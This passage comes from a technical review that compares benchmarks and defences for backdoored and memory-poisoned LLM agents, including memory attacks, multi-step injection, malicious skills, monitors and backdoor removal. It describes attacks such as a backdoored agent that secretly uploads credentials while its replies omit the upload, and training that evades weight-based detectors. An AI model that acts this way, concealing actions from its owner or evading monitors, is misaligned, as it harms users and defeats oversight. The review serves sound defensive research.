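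The benchmark's definition of a backdoor also requires benign behaviour without the trigger, but its scores don't measure this for tampered agents. This matters most for memory attacks, because when a fifth of the store is malicious, an ordinary question may well retrieve a poisoned record, and the agent would then misbehave without the trigger. The benchmark could show which attacks depend on the trigger by running each tampered agent on the clean tasks and reporting how often it did what the attacker wanted.

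## Benchmarks for memory, skills and stored instructions

An older suite, *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), does score backdoored agents when the trigger is absent. It tests 16 attacks and 11 defences on agents with 13 different backbones. The ten agents do jobs such as system administration, e-commerce and medical advice. An attack succeeds if the agent uses a tool the attacker supplied. Each tool is a simulation that takes no settings and always returns the same prewritten result, so the attack only has to make the agent pick the wrong tool.

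ASB places its backdoor in the system prompt's example plans, some of which contain a trigger and an extra step that uses the attacker's tool. The attacker has to supply the system prompt and get the trigger into the user's request, and might do both by posing as a prompt-writing service. The backdoor worked in 100% of trials on GPT-4o and 8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with an average of 42% across models.

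In ASB, the backdoored GPT-4o agent completed 78% of its tasks without the trigger, against 79% for the untampered agent. The paper's appendix describes the 78% as measured with the trigger present, which contradicts the main text. Even if the main text is correct, the score shows only that the agent stayed useful. ASB doesn't report a false trigger rate either, which would measure how often a backdoored agent used the attacker's tool without the trigger.

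Averages in this suite can hide large differences between models. One defence, which shuffles the steps in the example plans, raised the backdoor's average attack success rate (ASR) only from 42% to 44%. But the ASR fell from 96% to 40% on GPT-4o mini and rose from 18% to 94% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Memory poisoning was the weakest attack in ASB, with an average attack success rate of 8%, but memory attacks were very successful in *BackdoorAgent*. The attacker in *BackdoorAgent* controlled a fifth of the memory store, while the attacker in ASB couldn't write to the store directly and depended on the agent saving a poisoned plan and retrieving it later.

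### One score for usefulness and security

ASB has seven measures: the ASR, the refusal rate, task completion without an attack, task completion by a backdoored agent, two error rates for detectors, and a combined score called net resilient performance (NRP). With PNA as the share of tasks completed when there is no attack,

NRP = PNA × (1 − ASR)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed every task and had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 56.44%, so its score is 100% × (1 − 0.5644) = 43.56%. GPT-4o completed 79% of tasks and had an average ASR of 64.41%, so its score is 79% × (1 − 0.6441) = 28.12%. Mixtral had the lowest ASR of the 13 models, 19%, but it completed no tasks, so its score is zero. The score is useful mainly because an agent this weak looks secure on ASR alone.

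The score can also hide a tradeoff that the owner should decide. If one shopping agent completes 90% of its tasks and has an ASR of 50%, and another completes 50% and has an ASR of 10%, both score 45%. A shop whose agent holds customers' card details would probably want the second, while a shop whose agent only recommends shoes might prefer the first.

NRP multiplies results from separate tests, so it does not measure the share of tasks that an agent completes safely under attack. An agent can finish the user's task and use the attacker's tool in the same run. The ASR in the formula also averages five kinds of attack. If the formula used the ASR for the backdoor alone, GPT-4o would have an NRP of 0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.5%.

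### Poisoned memory from storage to repair

An ASB trial ends when the agent chooses a tool, with no attempt at cleanup afterwards. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) follows a malicious memory further. In one example, a supplier's document describes a temporary payment procedure that expires on 30 June. The agent saves the payment details but not the expiry date, so in July it pays an obsolete account.

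Each of the benchmark's 310 cases has three stages:

- Write: the agent meets the malicious content during an ordinary task. The stage succeeds for the attacker if the content's meaning is in memory afterwards.
- Execute: a harmless later request gives the agent a reason to consult its memory. The attack succeeds only if the agent retrieves the malicious content, acts on it and causes a specified harm, which the researchers check in the records of a simulated service.
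- Forget: the agent gets a general request to repair its memory, which doesn't identify the malicious entry. Repair succeeds if that entry is gone or harmless and every required legitimate memory is still there.

The last two stages start from separate copies of the same poisoned memory. The researchers ran every case on all 24 combinations of two harnesses, four memory systems and three models. On average, the malicious content reached memory in 84.2% of cases, and the agent retrieved it in 76.1%, acted on it in 53.7% and caused the specified harm in 50.3%. The biggest drop, about 22 percentage points, was between retrieving the content and acting on it.

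Agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but they did so without losing a required memory in only 56.1%.

The memory system could affect attack and repair very differently. "Native" below means the harness's own memory files.

| Harness and model | Memory system | Attacks that caused harm, of all cases | Selective repair, of poisoned cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Native | 59.0% | 46.3% |
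| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | A-MEM | 56.5% | 87.6% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | Native | 57.1% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | Mem0-Graph | 41.0% | 86.7% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Native | 64.5% | 37.1% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | A-MEM | 55.8% | 21.2% |

In the first pair, A-MEM prevented a net eight attacks out of 310, which could be chance, but it nearly doubled the repair rate. The two results can differ because an attack succeeds when a related request brings up the malicious note and the agent trusts it, while repair depends on whether the agent can find that note and change it without damaging the others. A memory system with accurate search may make both attacks and repairs more likely to succeed.

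A-MEM stores each memory as a separate note, so deleting one may leave the others intact, whereas an agent editing a shared text file can easily remove too much. This can't be the whole explanation, because A-MEM lowered the repair rate with two of the three models on the Hermes harness.

The repair rate should also be read alongside the number of poisoned cases. When Hermes with MiniMax-M3 switched from native memory to Mem0, its repair rate rose from 47% to 60%. But the number of poisoned cases rose from 184 to 270, so the number left unrepaired rose from 97 to 108.

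Chen, Xie and colleagues ran each case once. Of the three models tested, GPT-5.5 also helped write the cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded most of the checkpoints. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grades matched those of two human annotators about 91% of the time. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a poisoned agent behaves normally on unrelated requests. The newer *MemoryDojo*, which covers five memory systems and 155 multi-session trajectories, also found every system vulnerable, though the effects differed widely.

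### Attacks spread over harmless-looking steps

A malicious memory can look suspicious on its own, so an attacker may split it into parts. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which no single step looks malicious. An agent reads in a project note that release reports need a diagnostic section. A settings file later defines that section as an extract from the user's private notes. When the user asks for a release report, the agent copies private text into a shared document.

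Their benchmark, ClawTrojan, contains 339 attacks of this kind and 23 clean or borderline samples, in a simulated workspace modelled on OpenClaw. The attacks include 919 malicious steps, and an agent running on GPT-5.4 was compromised at 95.5% of them. In 89.1% of the attacks, the agent was compromised at every malicious step, a stricter measure that Tan and colleagues call full-chain ASR.

The way the benchmark was built inflates these figures. Each attack was tried on GPT-5.4, repaired if it didn't produce the intended result, and then tested on GLM-5.1. A high ASR on GPT-5.4 is therefore partly a result of this selection. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was not used in the selection, still had a very high step ASR of 88.0% and full-chain ASR of 74.3%.

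Each step also starts in a workspace that already contains whatever the earlier steps should have planted, so an agent that would have refused to save the first note can still encounter it in the next step. Full-chain ASR therefore combines results from separately prepared steps, and an attack that had to build up its own workspace might succeed less often.

Tan and colleagues contrast their results with those from two older prompt-injection suites, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, on which GPT-5.4 had an attack success rate of zero. They conclude that strong models now recognize attacks that arrive all at once. That is plausible, but the comparison can't show how much spreading out an attack contributes to its success, because the new attacks, unlike the older ones, were repaired until they worked on GPT-5.4. A fairer test would compare each spread-out attack with a version that puts the same malicious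 goal into one message.

Their defence, DASGuard, checks what the agent is about to write to memory, settings or skill files. It looks for text that would later act as an instruction, traces where that text came from, and removes it unless it came from the user or another trusted source. It also blocks unauthorized external actions, such as sending an email, because they can't be undone.

| Defence on GPT-5.4 | Step ASR | Full-chain ASR | False alarms on clean steps |
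|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 89.1% | 1.1% |
| CaMeL, the best existing defence tested | 74.3% | 52.5% | 5.4% |
| DASGuard | 15.8% | 5.9% | 13.0% |
| DASGuard without source labels | 92.7% | 82.6% | Not reported |

Nearly all of DASGuard's benefit comes from knowing where text originated, so it needs a harness that can track sources, and many don't. Its false alarm rate of 13.0% is a rough estimate because it is based on 12 false alarms in only 92 clean steps. Tan and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the defence and tried to get round it. The clean tasks in ClawTrojan contain no planted rule, so they can't show whether a compromised workspace would go unnoticed in everyday use.

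### Running a skill to check its label

Skill scanners are meant to detect malicious packages before anyone installs them. Testing these scanners requires skills with reliable labels. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones that they treat as benign. They generated 3,214 of the malicious skills, collected 703 from public sources and took 27 from the test suites of existing scanners.

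They verified the generated skills by running them. A coding agent in an isolated container loads the skill and receives a request that fits its advertised purpose. Monitoring software records the files the agent opens, the programs it starts and its network connections. The skill enters the benchmark if this activity matches the intended malicious behaviour, or if a language model judge is at least 70% confident that the behaviour occurred. Two researchers checked 300 of the accepted skills and agreed with every label. The 703 skills from public sources were reviewed by hand instead.

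The check is weaker for skills that attack only through written instructions, because these may leave no trace in the system records. For these skills, the judge reads the agent's reply and passes the skill if the agent either obeyed the malicious instruction or noticed it and refused. A pass therefore shows that the skill contains an attack, but not that the attack works.

A single short run also misses dormant behaviour. A skill that waits for December or a rare phrase would probably do nothing malicious during the run and so fail verification. The benchmark therefore tends to include skills that misbehave in normal use and leave out true backdoors, so a scanner's score on it is weak evidence of how well the scanner detects attacks such as SkillTrojan.

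The table gives results for five of the 12 scanner configurations. The first three use a language model to read a skill's instructions and code together.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
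| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

(The paper's abstract says that the best scanner catches 98.4% of code attacks and collapses on instruction attacks. Its results give 98.4% as Sentry's overall rate and 97.6% as its rate for instruction attacks. AI-Infra-Guard did drop sharply, from 99% on code to 75% on instructions.)

Half the skills in this benchmark are malicious, so its results understate the problem of false alarms where malicious skills are rarer. In a hypothetical registry of 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious, Sentry's scanner would catch about 98 of the malicious skills but also flag some 2,300 harmless ones, so only 4% of its warnings would be correct. VirusTotal would catch about 22 and flag ten harmless ones.

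The choice of malicious skills affects the results just as much. On the 703 from public sources, VirusTotal's detection rate rose from 21.6% to 87.9%, while AI-Infra-Guard's fell to 74.0%. Most of those skills try to get known kinds of malware installed, and VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, is good at recognizing malware. It caught 99% of the malware-installing skills but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials in other ways.

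### A contrast without an implant

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) introduces the b3 benchmark, which freezes an agent at a single call to its model. The benchmark inserts an attack directly into the text the model is about to read, either as a user's message or inside something like a document, so it does not test how the attack is planted. It scores the output from 0 to 1 by how close the output comes to achieving the attacker's goal.

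The attacks came from a game in which 947 people tried to break ten simulated agents. From 194,331 attempts, the researchers selected 210 of the strongest and ran each one five times against its target agent at each of three levels of protection. A model's vulnerability score is the mean over all outputs. Across 34 models, turning on reasoning generally lowered the score, while model size made little difference.

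This design suits a developer choosing a backbone, because the text, tools and attacks are the same for every model. But a poisoned document is already in the context when the test begins, so the score doesn't measure whether the agent would have retrieved it, whether the harness would have stored it, or what would have happened ten steps later. Bazinska and colleagues argue that a model that is weak on single steps will also be weak on longer attacks. It doesn't follow that a model that is strong on single steps will be strong on longer attacks, and ClawTrojan gives some reason to doubt it.

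### What each percentage counts

| Measure | What counts as one success | Counted out of | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASB, attack | The agent uses the attacker's simulated tool | Attacked tasks | 42.1%, average for the backdoor |
| MemSecBench, attack | A stored memory leads to a specified harm | All 310 cases | 50.3%, average |
| MemSecBench, repair | The malicious content is gone and required memories remain | Poisoned cases only | 56.1%, average |
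| ClawTrojan, step | The agent is compromised at one malicious step | 919 steps | 95.5%, GPT-5.4 |
| ClawTrojan, full chain | The agent is compromised at every malicious step of an attack | 339 attacks | 89.1%, GPT-5.4 |
| MalSkillBench | A scanner flags a malicious skill | 3,944 malicious skills | 98.4%, Sentry |
| b3 | No count, only a score for closeness to the attacker's goal | All outputs, averaged | 0.34, Kimi K2 Thinking |

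Other memory studies measure attacks in still other ways. *MemPoison* measures how often poisoned memory shifts an agent's response towards the attacker's target, which happened in 55% to 67% of cases. Dash and colleagues count successful retrievals only when the agent had already stored the malicious memory.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must measure its own quantity well. The paper's analogy for failing the first condition is a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. Ranking ClawTrojan's 95.5% above MemSecBench's 50.3% also fails it, because one is a share of steps and the other a share of complete attacks.

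The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking, even within one benchmark. With OpenClaw's native memory, MemSecBench's attacks caused harm in 183 of 310 cases on DeepSeek-V4-Pro (59.0%) and 177 of 310 on GPT-5.5 (57.1%), so DeepSeek looks slightly more vulnerable to the attack as a whole. But the malicious content reached memory in 298 cases on DeepSeek and only 240 on GPT-5.5. Once memory was poisoned, the attacks caused harm in 61.4% of cases on DeepSeek and 73.8% on GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 looks clearly more vulnerable at that stage.

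The suites use different attacks, so their results wouldn't be comparable even if they were all converted to the same denominator. The 210 attacks selected for b3 averaged a score of 0.56 across models and levels of protection, while the weaker attacks that Bazinska and colleagues released publicly averaged 0.18. The simulated agents and the scoring method were the same, so the threefold difference came from the choice of attacks.

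## Experiments on detecting and removing backdoors

The choice of attack affects tests of defences just as much. A detector that catches one obvious malicious command every time may miss a subtler one, and training that removes one backdoor may leave another intact. A defender's options also depend on their access to the system. Someone who runs an agent can see its tool calls and sometimes its whole trajectory, while someone who has downloaded the model can also examine its weights.

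### One hidden call, four detection methods

*SilentCall* compares four detection methods on the same backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to work as command-line agents. The agents behave normally until the system date reaches a chosen year. From then on, they usually make the tool call the user needs and a second one that uploads the user's credentials, but their replies describe only the requested work.

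The researchers trained three versions at each of the two sizes. All six had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99.6% and a false trigger rate of at most 0.6%, each measured on 1,000 requests. At the lowest randomness setting, none of the backdoored agents' replies mentioned the upload. The original models, shown the same call and its result, mentioned it more than 90% of the time, so the backdoored agents had learned to omit it. An owner who reads only the agent's replies would not find out about the upload.

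For comparison, the researchers also trained a clean model at each size on the same conversations without the poisoned half.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result with the backdoor | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool calls | The calls and the conversation | All 3,181 malicious calls caught | 1.73% of legitimate calls flagged |
| Repeated sampling at high randomness | The weights, and a way to recognize a malicious call | All six models flagged | Neither clean model flagged |
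| Auditing weights | The original model and the training recipe | Weights moved 1.5 and 2.2 times as far as the clean models' | Only one clean model per size |
| Alignment benchmarks | The tests and the training recipe | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

The alignment benchmarks measured truthfulness, social bias, stereotyping and excessive refusal. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the larger backdoored model scored 55.6% and its clean counterpart 55.3%. The original model had scored 67.0%, so a tester who compared only the original and backdoored models might have blamed the backdoor for a large drop that ordinary fine-tuning caused. These benchmarks average a model's behaviour over ordinary questions, and the backdoor does not change that behaviour before the trigger date.

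Training records don't help much either. In a separate series of runs, four models finished with almost the same training error, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

### Watching the actions

The monitor in *SilentCall* checks each tool call in two stages before the call runs. A classifier with 66 million parameters labels the call safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. If the label is critical, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request warrants the call.

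| Set-up | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% |
| With a judge of 2 billion parameters | 100% | 1.73% |
| With GPT-5-nano as the judge | 100% | 0.67% |
| With a judge of 0.8 billion parameters | 99.94% | 0.73% |

The judge matters because many legitimate commands look dangerous in isolation. Scheduling a job or changing permissions on a shared folder may be what the user asked for. A weak judge can also overrule the classifier when the classifier is right. The smallest judge approved two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged, in conversations where the user was already discussing cloud credentials.

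The 100% detection rate shows that the monitor recognizes one attack consistently, but it provides little evidence about others, because all 3,181 malicious calls contained the same command, placed in different conversations. The researchers acknowledge this and give no confidence interval for the rate. It is encouraging that the command was not in the classifier's training data, but the training did cover credential theft as a category.

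The false alarm rate of 1.73% is better supported, since it comes from 6,826 legitimate calls covering thousands of different commands. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would have about 17 of them blocked. The monitor would be faster in normal use than in the test, where nearly a third of the calls were malicious. It sent 42.9% of the test calls to the judge, and the average delay across all test calls was 0.52 seconds. With only legitimate calls, about 16% would go to the judge and the average delay would be roughly 0.2 seconds.

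This success seems to conflict with Boisvert and colleagues' finding that the guardrails they tested stopped few data leaks. Differences between the attacks probably explain most of the gap. An ordinary programming task rarely involves uploading all of a user's credentials, but sending a customer's details to another server can be routine. The judge could also compare each call with the conversation, which may have helped. Neither the judge nor the guardrails would be likely to notice a shopping agent that buys a suitable pair of shoes from the wrong seller.

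### Checking a plan against the request

A defender who can read the agent's thoughts as well as its actions can look for contradictions between them. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* introduces ReAgent, which checks at each step whether the action fits the thought before it. When the task is finished, ReAgent has the model reconstruct the user's instruction from the agent's thoughts alone, then compares the result with the real instruction.

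An attacker who hides a backdoor's behaviour from one check tends to expose it to the other. Suppose a user asks an agent to count the errors in a log file, and a backdoor makes it delete the file as well. If the agent's thoughts mention only counting, the deletion contradicts them and the action check should catch it. If the thoughts also mention deletion, the reconstructed instruction will include it and won't match the user's request.

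The researchers tested ReAgent on agents that shop, operate a computer or manage a database. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, with half of the training data poisoned. "Hidden in actions" below means the agent's thoughts looked innocent.

| Task | Attacks missed, hidden in actions | Attacks missed, visible in thoughts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer | 24–47% | 24–30% | 3–6% |
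| Managing a database | 2–33% | 4–10% | 5–10% |
| Shopping | 10–48% | 12–37% | 12–24% |

ReAgent did much better than the defences it was compared with. One of these, rewording the user's request before passing it to the agent, let through 84% to 99% of the database and shopping attacks. But ReAgent still missed 2% to 48% of attacks, which is high for an agent that can delete files. A stronger model may make a better checker. With GPT-4o, ReAgent missed 12% of the attacks on the computer-operating agent and raised false alarms on 6% of ordinary tasks.

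ReAgent's main weakness is malicious actions that fit the user's instruction, such as buying the attacker's preferred brand for a customer who asked only for shoes. ReAgent still caught more than half of these attacks in the shopping experiments, in at least one case because the reconstructed instruction named the brand and the customer's did not. False alarms were most common in shopping, perhaps partly because an agent without a backdoor also has to choose a brand. Some arose because the reconstructed instruction was vaguer than the original, for example "within my price range" instead of an exact limit.

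Another weakness is timing, because the action check runs during the task but the comparison of instructions has to wait until the end, when the files may already be gone. ReAgent also uses the agent's own model as the checker. The paper assumes that a backdoored model can still explain its reasoning properly, but an attacker who controls the training could try to teach it to approve its own malicious actions, which the experiments don't test.

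### Running the model at high randomness

Anyone who has the weights can run the model as often as they like before deploying it. Language models have a temperature setting that controls how randomly they choose each word. At high temperatures, a model sometimes produces text it would almost never write at lower ones, including the hidden call in *SilentCall*.

The researchers gave each model 1,000 ordinary requests with no trigger and repeated the set with different random seeds. The backdoored models made the hidden call on 0% to 0.6% of requests at a temperature of 0, and on 2.1% to 4.1% at 2.0. The clean models never made it in 12,000 trials at the two highest temperatures. The proposed rule flags a model that makes the call more than 15 times in 3,000 trials (0.5%). The lowest count among the backdoored models was 62.

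The test has a serious limitation, though, because the researchers recognized the hidden call by searching for text they had put there themselves, which a real defender wouldn't know to search for. A defender could use the monitor instead, but its false alarm rate of 1.73% is nearly as high as the 2.1% to be detected, even before allowing for the strange commands a clean model may write at high temperature. A person reading the flagged calls might still notice the same unfamiliar destination appearing repeatedly. The researchers suggest using their classifier for this but haven't tested it on other payloads.

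Some backdoors can be noticed without a special sampling temperature because they fire on ordinary requests. This was more common when the training data contained more poisoned than clean examples. In the series of 161 training runs, 20 of the 27 working backdoors trained this way fired on over 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 5 of the other 36.

### When does a weight check work?

Fine-tuning always changes a model's weights, so a difference from the original proves nothing. The audit in *SilentCall* therefore measures whether the suspect's weights changed more than those of a clean model trained the same way. For each block of weights, it uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

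D = max over w of |F_tuned(w) − F_original(w)|

Here F(w) is the share of weights that are at most w. If D is 0, the two distributions are identical. The audit summarizes each model by its largest D.

| Model size | Clean model | Backdoored model | Ratio | Ratio after equal training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

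The last column is the fairer comparison, because the backdoored models had about twice as much data and trained for twice as long. At the larger size, the ratio is 1.25, below the researchers' suggested threshold of 1.3. In that case, they would rely on a second measure, based on the model's internal activity, which separated backdoored from clean models at the larger size but barely did so at the smaller one. Because there was only one clean model per size, it is unclear how much these figures vary between clean training runs.

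The audit may also be detecting additional training rather than a backdoor. A model trained to do something harmless on certain dates, such as add a holiday greeting, might differ from the original as much as a backdoored model does. Training such a model would be a useful control.

The weight-based detector that Boisvert and colleagues tested flagged nearly every ordinary task, but this is compatible with the *SilentCall* audit's result. The audit gives one verdict per model and had a nearly perfect reference, a model trained on the same data without the poison. Boisvert and colleagues' detector classified individual tasks using a poorly matched reference.

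The audit needs a good reference because no single value of D separates clean models from backdoored ones. The clean 8-billion-parameter model had moved more than four times as far as the backdoored 4-billion-parameter one. A model hub such as Hugging Face could train a clean reference if the publisher disclosed the training recipe, but a dishonest publisher could misstate it, and the researchers haven't tested how inaccurate the recipe can be before the audit fails. Most people who download a model have neither the recipe nor the means to repeat the training.

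### Searching for the trigger

TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme that began in 2020, tested two approaches to finding backdoors in finished models. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters. Trigger inversion searches for an input that triggers the hidden behaviour. In their final report, Reese and colleagues describe weight analysis as fast and best suited to small models with a reference set available. It works less well on large models, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion takes far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

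Backdoors were hardest to detect in language models. Images and text differ so much that detectors built for one needed substantial work before they could handle the other. Language models also accept too many possible inputs to search exhaustively. A trigger can also be an idea or the course of a conversation, with no fixed words for a detector to recover. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for these models.

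They also found "natural Trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from its data without anyone planting them. For example, an image classifier might learn to associate cows with grass. So finding an input that reliably causes misbehaviour doesn't prove that somebody tampered with the model, although the owner may want to fix it either way.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner narrows its search by using language models' tendency to memorize training data. According to Matsuoka, it has the suspect model generate text freely, looks for memorized poisoned examples, and picks out recurring strings. It then ranks these strings by how they affect the model's output and attention (how strongly the model links different parts of the text). The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

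When the backdoor always produced the same output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. Six models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which varied from case to case. The scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all of these six.

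The scanner relies on the trigger being a memorable string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this premise on a backdoor triggered by a theme expressed in a certain tone. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The test covered only the scanner's sampling step, but the later steps can't rank a trigger that never appears in the samples.

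It may be possible to find a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic, calculated from the weights alone, that ranks every token in the vocabulary. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models of about 360 million parameters each. When the attacker adapted the training to evade the method, the method recovered none of 16 triggers, and the evasion didn't reduce the attack's success. Traces of the triggers were still in the weights, so a better statistic might find them.

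### Backdoors that survive safety training

An owner who wants to keep using a backdoored model has to remove the backdoor as well as find it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write exploitable code when the prompt contained a cue such as a particular year, then applied the main methods that developers use to make models safer. According to Huang and colleagues, the backdoors could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave on them. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so that it would misbehave less often without the trigger and the backdoor would be harder to find.

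Ordinary fine-tuning did little to remove the backdoor in the ReAgent experiments either. The researchers trained a backdoored database agent on up to 3,000 general conversations for one to three epochs, and its attack success rate was still between 93% and 98%.

### Planting one backdoor to remove another

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't train the model to ignore it. Huang and colleagues tested whether the defender could instead plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then remove both by training the model to behave normally when the known trigger appears.

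The experiments used Qwen3-8B on simulated banking, office and everyday tasks. The original backdoors had an attack success rate (ASR) of nearly 100% and almost never activated without their triggers. These triggers included a user's location, network address and language, and the backdoors' actions included deleting files and transferring money. The defender's backdoor always had a different trigger and action from the original.

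The paper reports 115 experiments and says that the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The second backdoor failed to install in 15 experiments, leaving 100, so the outcome counts look like percentages.

| State of the original backdoor after the defender planted the second one | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Its trigger still recognized, but its own action gone | 19 |
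| Partly active | 10 |
| Still active | 15 |
| Second backdoor failed to install | 15 |

The 56 experiments are 49% of all 115. The larger figure is more useful to a defender, who knows the second backdoor's trigger and can check whether that backdoor was successfully installed before continuing.

Huang and colleagues call the second outcome "rerouting", because the original trigger may now set off the defender's action instead of the attacker's. The trigger did so at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 cases. The defender's action in the experiments was harmful, but a real defender would choose a harmless one, so rerouting would pose little danger.

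The second step, unlearning the defender's backdoor, removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. The original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs with detailed records. The result depended somewhat on how the model was trained to respond to the defender's trigger. Training it to carry on with the user's task worked in 21 of 22 runs, while training it to announce the trigger and refuse the malicious action worked in 14 of 18.

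Those 40 runs lean towards original backdoors that the first step had already weakened, so they don't show how well unlearning works on the backdoors that are hardest to remove. The tests were also small. The banking suite has only 16 tasks, so zero successful attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to 17% at 95% confidence. The treatment did little harm to ordinary performance, but the original model completed only 50% to 69% of the tasks to begin with.

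An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. In models with two to four backdoors, the defender's first step erased only 28 of 78 (36%). Unlearning still worked fairly well. After the defender unlearned a newly added backdoor, the ASR of the original backdoors was below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. When the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned that backdoor directly, the ASR also fell below 5% for 52 of the 60 other backdoors (87%).

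### Recognizing a trigger without obeying it

A backdoored model has to recognize its trigger and then carry out the malicious action. Huang and colleagues trained models to write a set phrase when they recognized a trigger, which made it possible to measure the two abilities separately. After refusal training, the three models they checked still recognized the defender's trigger every time but almost never carried out the action. The refusal training was meant to produce this result, so it shows that a model can recognize a trigger without acting on it, but not that this usually happens.

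After removing one model's original backdoor, the researchers also examined its internal activity, using a method that estimates which words each layer is pushing the model to write. The model behaved normally when the original trigger appeared, but words related to the trigger were still among the top candidates in some layers. Whether further training could reconnect the trigger to a harmful action is unknown.

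Matsuoka cites research in which simple classifiers used the internal activity of sleeper-agent models to detect when the models were about to misbehave. The classifiers scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a random bad case above a random ordinary one. Some were trained on generic contrasts that didn't contain the trigger, so a defender who can read a model's activity while it runs may be able to stop a backdoor without knowing its trigger. These results come from laboratory models, and a backdoor designed to look normal internally could be harder to detect.

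### Must the known backdoor resemble the unknown one?

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar treatment to chat models, planting a dummy backdoor and then unlearning it. The original backdoors, triggered by a certain word, writing style or sentence structure, made a model comply with harmful requests. Across three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the treatment reduced the original backdoor's ASR from 55–93% to 0–7%.

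The table gives the ASRs for Llama-3.1-8B, measured on 99 harmful requests.

| Defence | Word trigger | Style trigger | Sentence-structure trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals, with no trigger | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

BEEAR, which trains a model to stay safe when its internal activity is disturbed, came closest. But when the trigger was a word, it cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy backdoor left Llama about as helpful as before and lowered Mistral's score by roughly half a point.

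The method seems to work because different backdoors with the same purpose change a model's internal activity in similar ways. Iwahana and colleagues subtracted the activity for an ordinary request from the activity for the same request with a trigger, then compared these differences between pairs of triggers. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for different kinds. Similar answers could explain some of this similarity, but it remained high in the four cases where the two triggers produced clearly different answers.

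However, the dummy must have the same purpose as the unknown backdoor. A dummy that made the model begin its answers with an insult barely reduced the ASR of a backdoor for harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues therefore assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants, but not the trigger. A defender could plant several dummies with different purposes, but this would take more computation and might damage the model.

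The agent experiments seem to contradict this, since Huang and colleagues removed backdoors whose actions differed from the defender's. A likely explanation is that all their backdoors followed the same routine, in which the model announced that it had noticed a trigger, carried out a prescribed task with its tools, and returned to the user's request. Unlearning one backdoor may have disrupted this routine. This shared routine would also explain why an original backdoor never stayed fully active when the defender's trigger was of the same type, since triggers of the same type had the same announcement.

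A real attacker has no reason to include an announcement and would probably prefer to leave it out. The next experiment should therefore use silent backdoors that differ in structure as well as in trigger and action. Small details can also affect whether a backdoor survives. When Huang and colleagues retrained five backdoors that had survived the first step, using examples written by a different model, four no longer survived.

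### Clean fine-tuning and unlearning

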